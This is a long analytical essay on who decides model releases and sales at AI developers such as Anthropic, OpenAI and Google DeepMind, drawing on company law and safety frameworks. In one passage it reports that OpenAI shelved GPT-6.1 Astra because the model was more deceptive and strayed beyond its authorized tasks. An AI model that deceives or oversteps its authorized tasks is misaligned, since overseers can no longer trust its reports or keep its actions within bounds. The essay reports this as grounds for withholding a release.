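Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. No other rule at the leading developers comes as close to covering a handover of weights. But the trust could not veto the transfer. To oppose it, the trust would have had to persuade its directors to vote against the deal or replace them. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days to intervene in transfers of stock with at least half of the votes.

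Anthropic's prospectus left Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, unsure who has the final say on releases. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The answer is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document on how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models.

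*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic approves releases. Before each release, an internal team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the company prepares a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. They can delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, whom the trust had elected as directors.

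The executives need higher approval in one case. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds relatively little risk because other companies' models already create that risk, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Like a Holzmüller approval, this requirement depends on a test that is open to interpretation. Somebody has to decide whether the argument "relies heavily" on that claim before the matter reaches the board and the trust. Suppose a Risk Report justifies a release on the grounds that the filters work well and that competitors already offer an equally dangerous model. Executives could sincerely conclude that the filters were the main reason and that they needed no approval. A trustee reading the same report might disagree. Sharma recommends that investors ask who makes sure that the required approvals are in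 place, and how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

Unlike the German doctrine, the requirement gives Anthropic's stockholders no part in the approval, although the founders are represented on the board.

### Who can enforce or overrule the trust

Little of this was public before the offering. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and said it could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The company published the trust agreement with its S-1.

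The agreement is hard for outside stockholders to enforce. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake until the litigation ends. The founders' special share and any shares the trustees own do not count towards the total. At the closing price of November 20, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Even if only half of its stock carried votes, a 10% stake would cost about $75 billion. The Holzmüller plaintiff, who held 7.8%, could not have met this condition alone. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The 10% condition does not apply to other kinds of stockholder lawsuits.

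The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The board's nominating and governance committee has only the right to be notified beforehand. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so at least one founder learns who is about to join the trust. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the trust looked like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

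The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch about the 2024 charter, gives the thresholds. One route required 75% of the voting power, rising to 85% from November 2025, and the agreement of three quarters of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block the change, and the trust was about to gain the right to elect three.

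Anthropic's S-1 also provides for a class of stock that goes only to employees other than the founders and carries votes on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that this stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says the votes concern specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, employees can protect the trust from the founders by refusing to join them. But there is no sign that employees can vote on the release of a model.

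### Who would decide a sale of Anthropic

A merger of a Delaware company normally needs approval from its board and then from holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power. A sale of substantially all its assets normally needs the same majority vote. If these general rules apply to Anthropic, the trust and the founders can each stop a sale, at different stages.

The board votes first. Four directors chosen by the trust could reject the deal if they voted together. The trust cannot tell them how to vote, because directors must decide for themselves, but it can remove a director if it loses confidence in their judgment.

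The stockholders vote next, and the founders' 50.1% of the votes is enough to approve or reject the deal. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If a German three-quarters majority applied to the votes, and everyone voted, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough to approve the sale. It would take another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the 49.9 that belong to the ordinary shares, though the founders hold some of those votes themselves.

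A deal like the one between Nvidia and Poolside might avoid the stockholder vote, though the directors could still stop it if it came before the board. The old charter's notice rule might also apply if the deal included a capable model, but perhaps not if it covered only the software used to build one.

### The foundation and the safety committee at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds only 26% of the equity but controls the corporation because it can appoint and remove every director.

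The attorneys general of Delaware and California could influence this restructuring because they supervise charities. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025, California's attorney general set out conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, completed a parallel review the next day. The California memorandum confirms the foundation's power over the directors. OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission on questions of safety and security, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

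The memorandum also covers releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker notes that it can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Usually, though, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, assigns them this decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the model's risks and recommended safeguards.

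OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but a release does not need its consent. If Altman approved a model on Tuesday for release on Thursday and the committee could not agree on a position by then, the release would go ahead. If the committee's consent were necessary, the release would have to wait. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must consent, but only to Risk Reports that rest on a particular kind of argument. OpenAI's committee can intervene in any release, but it must do so on its own initiative, so it has to learn about problems in time to act.

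The committee also needs some independence from the people whose decisions it reviews. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considered the settlement stronger than earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants. OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a director of the foundation in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

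Formal power does not guarantee that a board's decision will last. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

If every share had one vote and a sale of OpenAI needed a majority, the foundation could not approve or block the sale alone with its 26% stake. But the board has to approve a merger before the stockholders vote, and the foundation can replace directors who support a merger it opposes.

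### Developers without a mission body

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI have no known counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and SpaceXAI to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Meta and Microsoft develop models alongside much larger businesses. At all four, management decides whether to release a model, under a board's supervision and subject to any promises in the company's safety policy.

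These companies also do much more than build models, which affects whether a sale needs a stockholder vote. Alphabet could sell Google DeepMind and still own a search engine and an advertising business, so a court would be unlikely to find that it had sold substantially all its assets, even if the buyer obtained one of the most capable models. A merger of the whole parent company would normally need a stockholder vote. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would decide the result because he controls most of the votes. The same transaction can therefore need a stockholder vote at a company that only develops AI but not at a conglomerate, although the risk to the public is the same.

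| Developer | Who normally decides a release | Who else can stop it or must approve | Who decides a sale or merger of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must both approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on the low added risk | Board, with four of seven seats filled by the trust; then stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders |
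| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated substitute | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt any release | Board appointed by the foundation; then stockholders |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | Management | The company's or parent's board; no known mission body | The parent's board for a sale of the AI business; usually also its stockholders for a merger of the whole group |

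The last column applies the general rules of company law. A charter can add further approvals.

### What a capability threshold triggers

The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework are safety frameworks, published policies on how a developer identifies and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. Many of them center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to take stronger precautions.

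Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* how such a rule should work. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard. If they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

A developer might, for example, test whether its model can break into a simulated company network without help. It could decide in advance that if the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts, it will release the model only if the filters on the hosted service block 99% of requests for such attacks. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts and the filters block 95% of the requests, the developer should hold the model back and improve the filters. Once they block 99%, it may release the model, even though the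 model is still just as capable of breaking into networks.

A safeguard that works for one kind of release may be useless for another. For example, filters on a hosted service do nothing once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without them. A threshold that permits a hosted release with filters should therefore not automatically permit publishing the weights.

A capability threshold written like this is a fixed trigger, but thresholds are often worded much more loosely. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Such thresholds are open to interpretation, and the executives who want to release the model may also be the people who interpret them.

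Several companies assess their model's risk relative to the risk that competitors already create. Suppose two developers each have a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Each could argue that its own release adds little risk because the other's model is available. Both might then release models that neither would have released alone, and the safety standard would fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve such arguments, so its executives at least do not have the final decision.

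Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies name the decision-makers, which Stelling and colleagues found unusual. Most of the twelve frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and they used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

The law has begun to give these promises some force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the *AI Act* by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting specified criteria.

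### How the frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues at the organization SaferAI compared the frameworks using 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public. The researchers gave each of the twelve companies a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

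Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the highest score any company had reached on each criterion. This company would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. The governance ceiling was 55 percentage points above the median, a wider gap than in any other area. In risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39%.

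A low ceiling may mean that nobody yet knows how to do something well, such as estimating the chance that a model will cause a disaster. A high ceiling with a low median means that somebody has already written the rule and most competitors have not adopted it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, which have long had risk officers and auditors. A developer could therefore give someone a veto without waiting for new research.

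Few had done so by December 2025. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a position in detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

These figures measure written commitments, so a company would score well with a detailed framework it ignored and badly with a vague framework and a cautious chief executive. The researchers acknowledge this and say that scoring involved subjective judgment. Their benchmark is also demanding. It compares a young industry's paperwork with that of nuclear power, and it builds on a proposal by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos. The low overall scores are therefore weak evidence that the companies are reckless, but better evidence that outsiders often cannot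 tell from a framework who would decide. The companies may also have revised their frameworks in the year since.

### Three decisions in 2026

In three prominent cases in 2026, a developer voluntarily held back or delayed a model. These cases don't show what happens when management wants to go ahead and a board, trust or committee objects.

In April Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organizations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure of a practical gain in finding them. Under the process Sharma describes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer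 decide whether to restrict a release. The board and the trust are not known to have voted on the Mythos restriction. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction was a choice between forms of release, and a simple vote for or against might not have captured that choice. If a trustee had been asked in April whether to approve "the release of Mythos", the trustee's vote could have meant a public service, access for a few dozen organizations or no access at all.

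In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company had planned to release the model in October. The decision concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Jain may not have made the decision, since the Preparedness Framework gives the final say to Altman or a substitute. The Safety and Security Committee is not known to have used its power to halt the release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

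On November 30 Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

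The announcement clearly identifies only one decision-maker, Amodei, who spoke for the company. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators, because it wanted the rest of the industry to slow down too. The delay went further than he expected, but it may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

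A rule that required approval only for releases would not have covered this decision, because a company cannot release a model it has not yet trained. Anthropic can, however, use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

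## The case for leaving these decisions to management and the board

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently without a vote by anyone outside its management. People who would leave releases and sales to management and the board see no reason to require one. In the strongest version of their view, managers decide, the directors see the evidence and can step in, and nobody above the directors has to consent.

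### Who understands the model and who answers for it

Suppose a new model breaks into a simulated company network in 30% of its attempts. Whether that is alarming depends on how much help the testers gave it, whether more computing time would raise the figure, and how closely the network resembled a real one. The people who ran the test can answer these questions quickly, but a shareholder who gets the same report has little to compare the percentage with.

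Wang (2026) presents this argument fairly in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, although he opposes part of it. Developers of the most capable models often know more than their customers about how to test them, how their abilities grow and what early signs of catastrophic risk look like. They can also act before a dangerous ability spreads. Wang works for a company and promotes his own scheme for approving what AI systems do inside businesses, so he has an interest in limiting developers' authority. He still concludes that strong control at the developer level is justified for the most dangerous capabilities.

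Wang objects that developers can end up with "authority without consequence". If a bank lets a model move customers' money, the bank answers for the mistakes, so Wang wants the bank to have the final say over each transfer. The phrase also applies to the decision to release a model. If a release goes badly, managers may lose their jobs or face a claim from their own company, but strangers would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack carried out with the model.

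Shareholders have even less at stake, though. They can lose only what they paid for their shares, and they seldom have to justify a vote. In Germany a vote can reduce accountability, because a lawful resolution shields managers from claims by the company. Managers who proposed a reckless release might therefore be better protected from such claims with shareholder approval than without it.

### Why German writers left strategy to the board

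Company law does not give shareholders a vote on every decision that affects the share price. Löbbe points out that the German management board's powers are so wide that using them can substantially reduce the value of the shares. For example, a carmaker's board can stop developing petrol engines without a shareholder vote, even if the decision halves the share price.

Some critics thought the 1982 ruling had already gone too far, because judges had changed the division of powers that the legislature had set. The Federal Court of Justice later kept the exception within "narrow limits". Löbbe reports that most scholars would not extend it to new strategies or large speculative deals, partly for practical reasons and partly because of how they understood shareholders' rights.

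A shareholder vote can undermine a speculative deal by revealing it in advance. If a developer wants to buy €2 billion of chips before the price rises, calling a vote would alert the sellers, who could then raise the price. A new strategy is hard to put to a vote because there may be no single moment when it is adopted. A developer can move from chatbots to software agents through a dozen unremarkable budget decisions.

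A Holzmüller approval protects a say that shareholders already have, such as their vote on new capital for the harbour business. Shareholders of an AI developer have never had a say over which products it sells. A vote on releases would therefore be a new power, and its supporters would need to justify it on grounds other than Holzmüller.

The case for leaving the decision to management and the board is strongest for a hosted release, which is an ordinary product decision with unusual risks. It is weaker for publishing the weights, because the company permanently gives away something it could have kept selling. It is weakest for a sale of the core capability, since both German and Delaware law already give shareholders a vote once a sale covers nearly everything the company owns.

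### Thirty days' notice and four models in seven weeks

A German company must call a general meeting at least 30 days in advance under section 123 of the *Stock Corporation Act*. If shareholders have to register beforehand, the registration period is added, which typically makes the notice period about 36 days.

AI developers now release models faster than that. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. If the first came out at the start of those 49 days and the fourth at the end, the average gap was about 16 days. Google's parent Alphabet is a Delaware company, so the German rule does not bind it, but the figures show what such a rule would do:

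- If each vote had to take place before the company could call the next meeting, four votes would take at least 120 days, or about 17 weeks.
- If the notice periods could overlap, Google could keep its pace, but each model would come out at least 30 days after it was ready.

A month's delay matters commercially. On October 28 Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. Three weeks later the firm ranked Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google had called a shareholder meeting on the day Carbon was ready, shareholders would have voted in late November, after competitors had overtaken the model.

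The company could call the meeting earlier, while it was still testing the model. But the invitation has to contain the board's proposal, so the board would be recommending approval before it knew how the model had performed. There would be fewer meetings if one vote covered a whole family of models, or if the rule applied only to a model more capable than any the developer had released before. But a vote on a whole family would also weaken the check, because shareholders would be approving models that did not exist yet.

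Delay can also harm safety. A developer may find that users can trick its current model into giving dangerous help, and that a newer, more capable model resists the trick. If releasing the newer model requires a vote, the company must either leave the vulnerable one running for a month or switch the service off.

Speed is a much weaker argument when a step is irreversible. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after offering the model as a service. It would have lost some attention by waiting another 30 days, but the weights will stay public permanently.

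### Security findings in a shareholders' meeting

A board can discuss a dangerous finding in private. The law requires members of a German company's management and supervisory boards to keep its secrets, and a Delaware board can meet privately with its security staff. But anyone, including a competitor or a hostile government acting through a middleman, can join a listed company's general meeting by buying one share.

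A new model might find a way into software that many hospitals use, and the repair might take two months. That finding would be among the most important facts in deciding whether to release the model, but explaining it to shareholders would alert attackers before the hospitals could protect themselves. German law lets the management board refuse to answer a question at the shareholder meeting if the answer would seriously harm the company, but the shareholders would then vote without knowing the main risk. Delaware law gives directors less room to withhold the finding, since they must disclose all material facts when they ask stockholders for a vote.

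The company could give shareholders only a general description of the finding, such as "a serious security weakness in third-party software". That might be enough for shareholders who trust the board, but they would probably follow its recommendation anyway. A small body whose members owe a duty of confidentiality could see the full report, so the need for secrecy is a far stronger argument against a shareholder vote than against approval by a trust or a supervisory board.

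### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

All these arguments assume that the directors get the facts. Former directors of OpenAI say that they often did not.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023, gave the best-known example. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The company had launched the chatbot in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the account in a video deposition that a jury saw in May 2026. The jury was hearing a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

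Toner made the more serious charge that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The other much-discussed episode concerns GPT-4. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of the model in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted to know that people would follow the process once models became more powerful.

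*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes the safety board as a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft. It says Altman failed to tell the directors about the India test. He had also told them that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central gives a similar account of the India test but also relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, so it is not independent confirmation. Campbell's testimony is separate evidence that the test took place without the evaluation.

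Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

OpenAI's leaders dispute this account. Daily Journal reports that Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." In 2024 Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He and fellow director Larry Summers wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project and that the model behind it had been available for more than eight months.

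The new board had commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the reviewers found that trust had broken down between Altman and the earlier board, and that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security. The judge in Musk's case later adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

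These replies answer some of the charges better than others. If the model behind ChatGPT was already available, even a strict rule on releasing the most capable model might not have covered the launch. But nothing in Taylor and Summers's defence of the launch or in the summary of the review contradicts the claim that the directors learned of it afterwards. Altman's openness towards a new board is little evidence of how he treated the old one. Still, Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him and have reason to defend that decision, and most of the testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by a competitor.

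David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who was a paid expert for Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. The lawyers had asked him to assume that this conduct occurred. His point is sound even if those facts are wrong, because a board that learns only about the releases that went badly cannot supervise the others.

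If the accounts are true, the chief executive made the decisions in practice. But the accounts do not show that another veto would have helped. OpenAI already had a safety board that was supposed to review models before release, and the accounts describe people bypassing it. McCauley's proposed remedy was stronger government regulation. OpenAI's new board also said AI requires effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

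### Better reporting instead of a veto

Supporters of board control can reply that a badly informed board needs better information, and that the law already requires directors to seek it. In Delaware this duty goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for getting the information they need. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

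*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of the bacteria for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed a way to monitor it themselves.

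Model safety is plausibly just as critical for a company that sells little else. A board that took *Marchand* seriously could give a committee responsibility for it, require a report ten days before each major release, and have the head of safety report directly to the directors. Under such a rule, OpenAI's board would have learned of ChatGPT from the company, if managers had counted the launch as major.

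In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty to look out for warning signs in their own area and report them upwards. Section 90 of the German *Stock Corporation Act* goes further in one respect, by requiring the management board to tell the supervisory board about transactions that may matter greatly for profitability or liquidity, if possible early enough for the supervisory board to comment first. The rule does not give the supervisory board a veto, and a launch that managers regard as a small research project could escape this rule too.

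The Delaware duties are limited. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that reads every safety report and then approves a dangerous release has met its oversight duty. Delaware courts have also applied *Caremark* mainly to breaches of the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on mortgage securities, because judging business risk is the board's task. Releasing a risky model can be lawful. But if a developer breaks the safety framework it has published under California's SB-53, it may also break the law, and directors who knowingly let that happen would be easier to sue.

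Stockholders bring such a lawsuit on the company's behalf, normally after the damage is done, and any money they win goes to the company, not to the people the model harmed. In 2022 OpenAI's directors did not face that risk from stockholders, because they ran a nonprofit, which has no owners. The attorneys general were chiefly responsible for supervising them.

Well-informed directors also need something they can do short of dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, when a tender offer was about to let employees sell their shares. Staff sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to bring him back, and the board gave in within days. Postponing a single release would have been a much smaller step. A Delaware board can order a postponement under its existing powers, but only if it hears about the release beforehand.

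## The case for an open test enforced by courts, applied to three AI decisions

Better reporting would give directors more information, but they would still make the final decision. Supporters of an open test think some decisions are too serious to leave to directors, and that nobody can list them all in advance. They want the law to set a general standard, so that when somebody sues, a court can decide whether the board was entitled to make that decision alone.

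### What the authors of a list cannot foresee

The history of Holzmüller supports this view. When Germany's parliament passed the *Stock Corporation Act* in 1965, it dealt with the dangers people knew about. The Act included rules on groups of companies and a shareholder vote on transfers of all assets, but it did not provide for a company that moved 80% of its business into its own subsidiary. Löbbe explains that courts had worried about parent companies that stripped their subsidiaries of assets and left creditors with an empty company. Only in the 1970s did commentators notice that a group could also harm the parent's own shareholders.

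The case also shows how easily a decision can fall just outside a listed category. J.F. Müller & Sohn kept its wood trade, so it did not transfer all its assets, although the plaintiff considered that trade relatively unimportant by then.

Legislators often add to such lists only after something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Holger Fleischer, quoted in *Say on Corporate Acquisitions* (Hollerung, 2025), observed that company law often advances through scandals, in reaction to spectacular collapses and burst bubbles.

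The problem is worse for AI developers because their technology changes quickly. A lawyer listing a software company's most serious decisions in 2015 would have thought of mergers and patent sales, but probably not of publishing a trained model. Even an up-to-date list leaves gaps. If a developer needs approval to publish any model that scores above 80% on a hacking evaluation, its managers can publish one that scores 78%, along with instructions for training it further. Users may train it past the limit within a week, even though the managers followed the rule. A court applying a general test could consider what the managers knew would happen.

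Löbbe counts Marcus Lutter, Bernhard Großfeld and Klaus Brondics among the few writers who welcomed the 1982 ruling at first. Großfeld and Brondics were mainly interested in the lawsuit it allowed. They announced in the title of their 1982 article that the shareholder action had arrived in German law too.

Brondics (1988), in *Die Aktionärsklage*, set out the reasoning at book length. Shareholders are supposed to get a say in the company's decisions in return for risking their money, but Brondics thought this bargain had broken down. Small shareholders faced a powerful management and large shareholders with far more votes. Some of their statutory remedies did not fit the problem, and others required a bigger stake than most of them owned. He saw the 1982 ruling as a breakthrough because it let a single shareholder take such a dispute to court. The book opens with a line from an old Prussian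 code, under which anyone who has a legal right also has the means to exercise it. But he also warned against a "dictatorship of the minority over the majority".

Lutter wanted to apply the ruling broadly. According to Löbbe, he thought selling a division could require a vote, just as moving it into a subsidiary did, and he later proposed a threshold of only 15% of the company's assets. The Federal Court of Justice rejected such broad readings in Gelatine. But it kept the test open, so it could also find mediatisation in a manoeuvre unlike the one in 1982.

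### Bayer's purchase of Monsanto

Hollerung begins his case for shareholder votes on large purchases with Bayer, a German maker of medicines and farm chemicals. In 2016 Bayer agreed to buy the American seed and weedkiller company Monsanto for $63 billion in cash, without asking its own shareholders. The appeal ruling on Commerzbank's purchase of Dresdner Bank gave Bayer good legal grounds for not asking them. Commerzbank's law firm, Hengeler Mueller (2010), had announced that ruling in December 2010.

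Some investors objected while Bayer was still pursuing the deal. City AM's *We can’t Bayer it* quotes a fund manager at Henderson who thought the price was very high and the purchase was a major departure from the strategy Bayer had described for years. The manager also criticized the board's decision "to deny shareholders any opportunity to vote on it".

The purchase closed in June 2018. By April 2019, more than 13,000 plaintiffs were seeking damages over Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, which they said caused cancer. Fortune (2019) described the resulting fall in Bayer's shares as the biggest and quickest loss of value in the history of the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

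German shareholders vote every year on whether to endorse the management board's conduct. At Bayer's meeting on April 26, 2019, 55.52% of the votes cast were against endorsement, according to Bayer's *Voting Results Stockholders’ Meeting 2019* (2019). Many shareholders did not vote, so the opposing votes represented about 31% of the company's capital. No sitting management board of a DAX company had lost such a vote before, and approval above 95% is typical, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Shareholders rebuke Bayer bosses over Monsanto-linked stock rout* (2019). The Western Producer's *Bayer shareholders vent ire over Monsanto-linked stock rout* reports that Deutsche Bank's asset manager DWS said Bayer should have consulted its shareholders before the takeover.

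The vote had no legal consequences. The supervisory board met immediately after the annual general meeting and unanimously backed the managers, according to CHEManager's *Bayer AGM Censures Leaders for Monsanto Woes* (2019).

A claim for damages would not have been an adequate substitute for an earlier vote. Bayer's supervisory board had asked the law professor Mathias Habersack whether the managers had breached their duty of care. In *Stellungnahme zum Rechtsgutachten vom 18. April 2019*, Habersack argued that the business judgment rule protected them, because their choice was defensible on what they knew at the time. They had memoranda from an American law firm, and regulators around the world agreed that weedkillers of this type did not cause cancer when used properly. If Habersack is right, managers can lawfully make a decision that turns out disastrously, and shareholders who want protection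 need a say beforehand. According to Löbbe, Habersack had earlier counted purchases of companies among the possible Holzmüller cases.

A vote might well not have stopped the purchase. In May 2018, weeks before the deal closed, 97.19% of the votes endorsed the managers' conduct, according to Bayer's *Voting Results Stockholders' Meeting 2018* (2018). The Henderson manager had complained about price and strategy, and shareholders without the American memoranda would probably not have judged the legal risk better than the board. But under a three-quarters rule, opponents with slightly more than a quarter of the capital present could have blocked the deal for any reason. The vote would have had to come before Bayer signed, because withdrawing afterwards would, according to Habersack, have meant paying Monsanto $2 billion.

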